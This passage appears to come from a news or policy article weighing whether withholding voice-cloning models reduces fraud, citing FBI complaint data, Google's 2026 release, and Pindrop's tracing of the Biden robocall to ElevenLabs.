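Nobody has measured how much fraud a company prevented by withholding a voice cloner, though researchers have measured how long copies took to appear, whether some safeguards stop an unauthorised clone, and how natural the open models sound. The FBI first reported AI-related complaints for 2025, so there is no comparable figure for the years when OpenAI and Microsoft were withholding their models and most start-ups were new.

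Google's release in September 2026 is a partial test of whether holding a model back reduces harm. If complaints about cloned voices jump in 2027, the product may be one cause, but downloadable voice cloners improved in the same period and would be another.

Tracing fakes to the tools that made them would give a clearer answer. The security company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs as the source of the Biden recording within days. If investigators did the same for a few hundred scam calls, they could see how many used tools from large companies, tools from start-ups or downloaded models. Brookman says the culprits in the vast majority of the cases he describes used commercial tools instead of building their own, but his examples come largely from news reports and stories that Consumer Reports members sent in, so they may not be typical.
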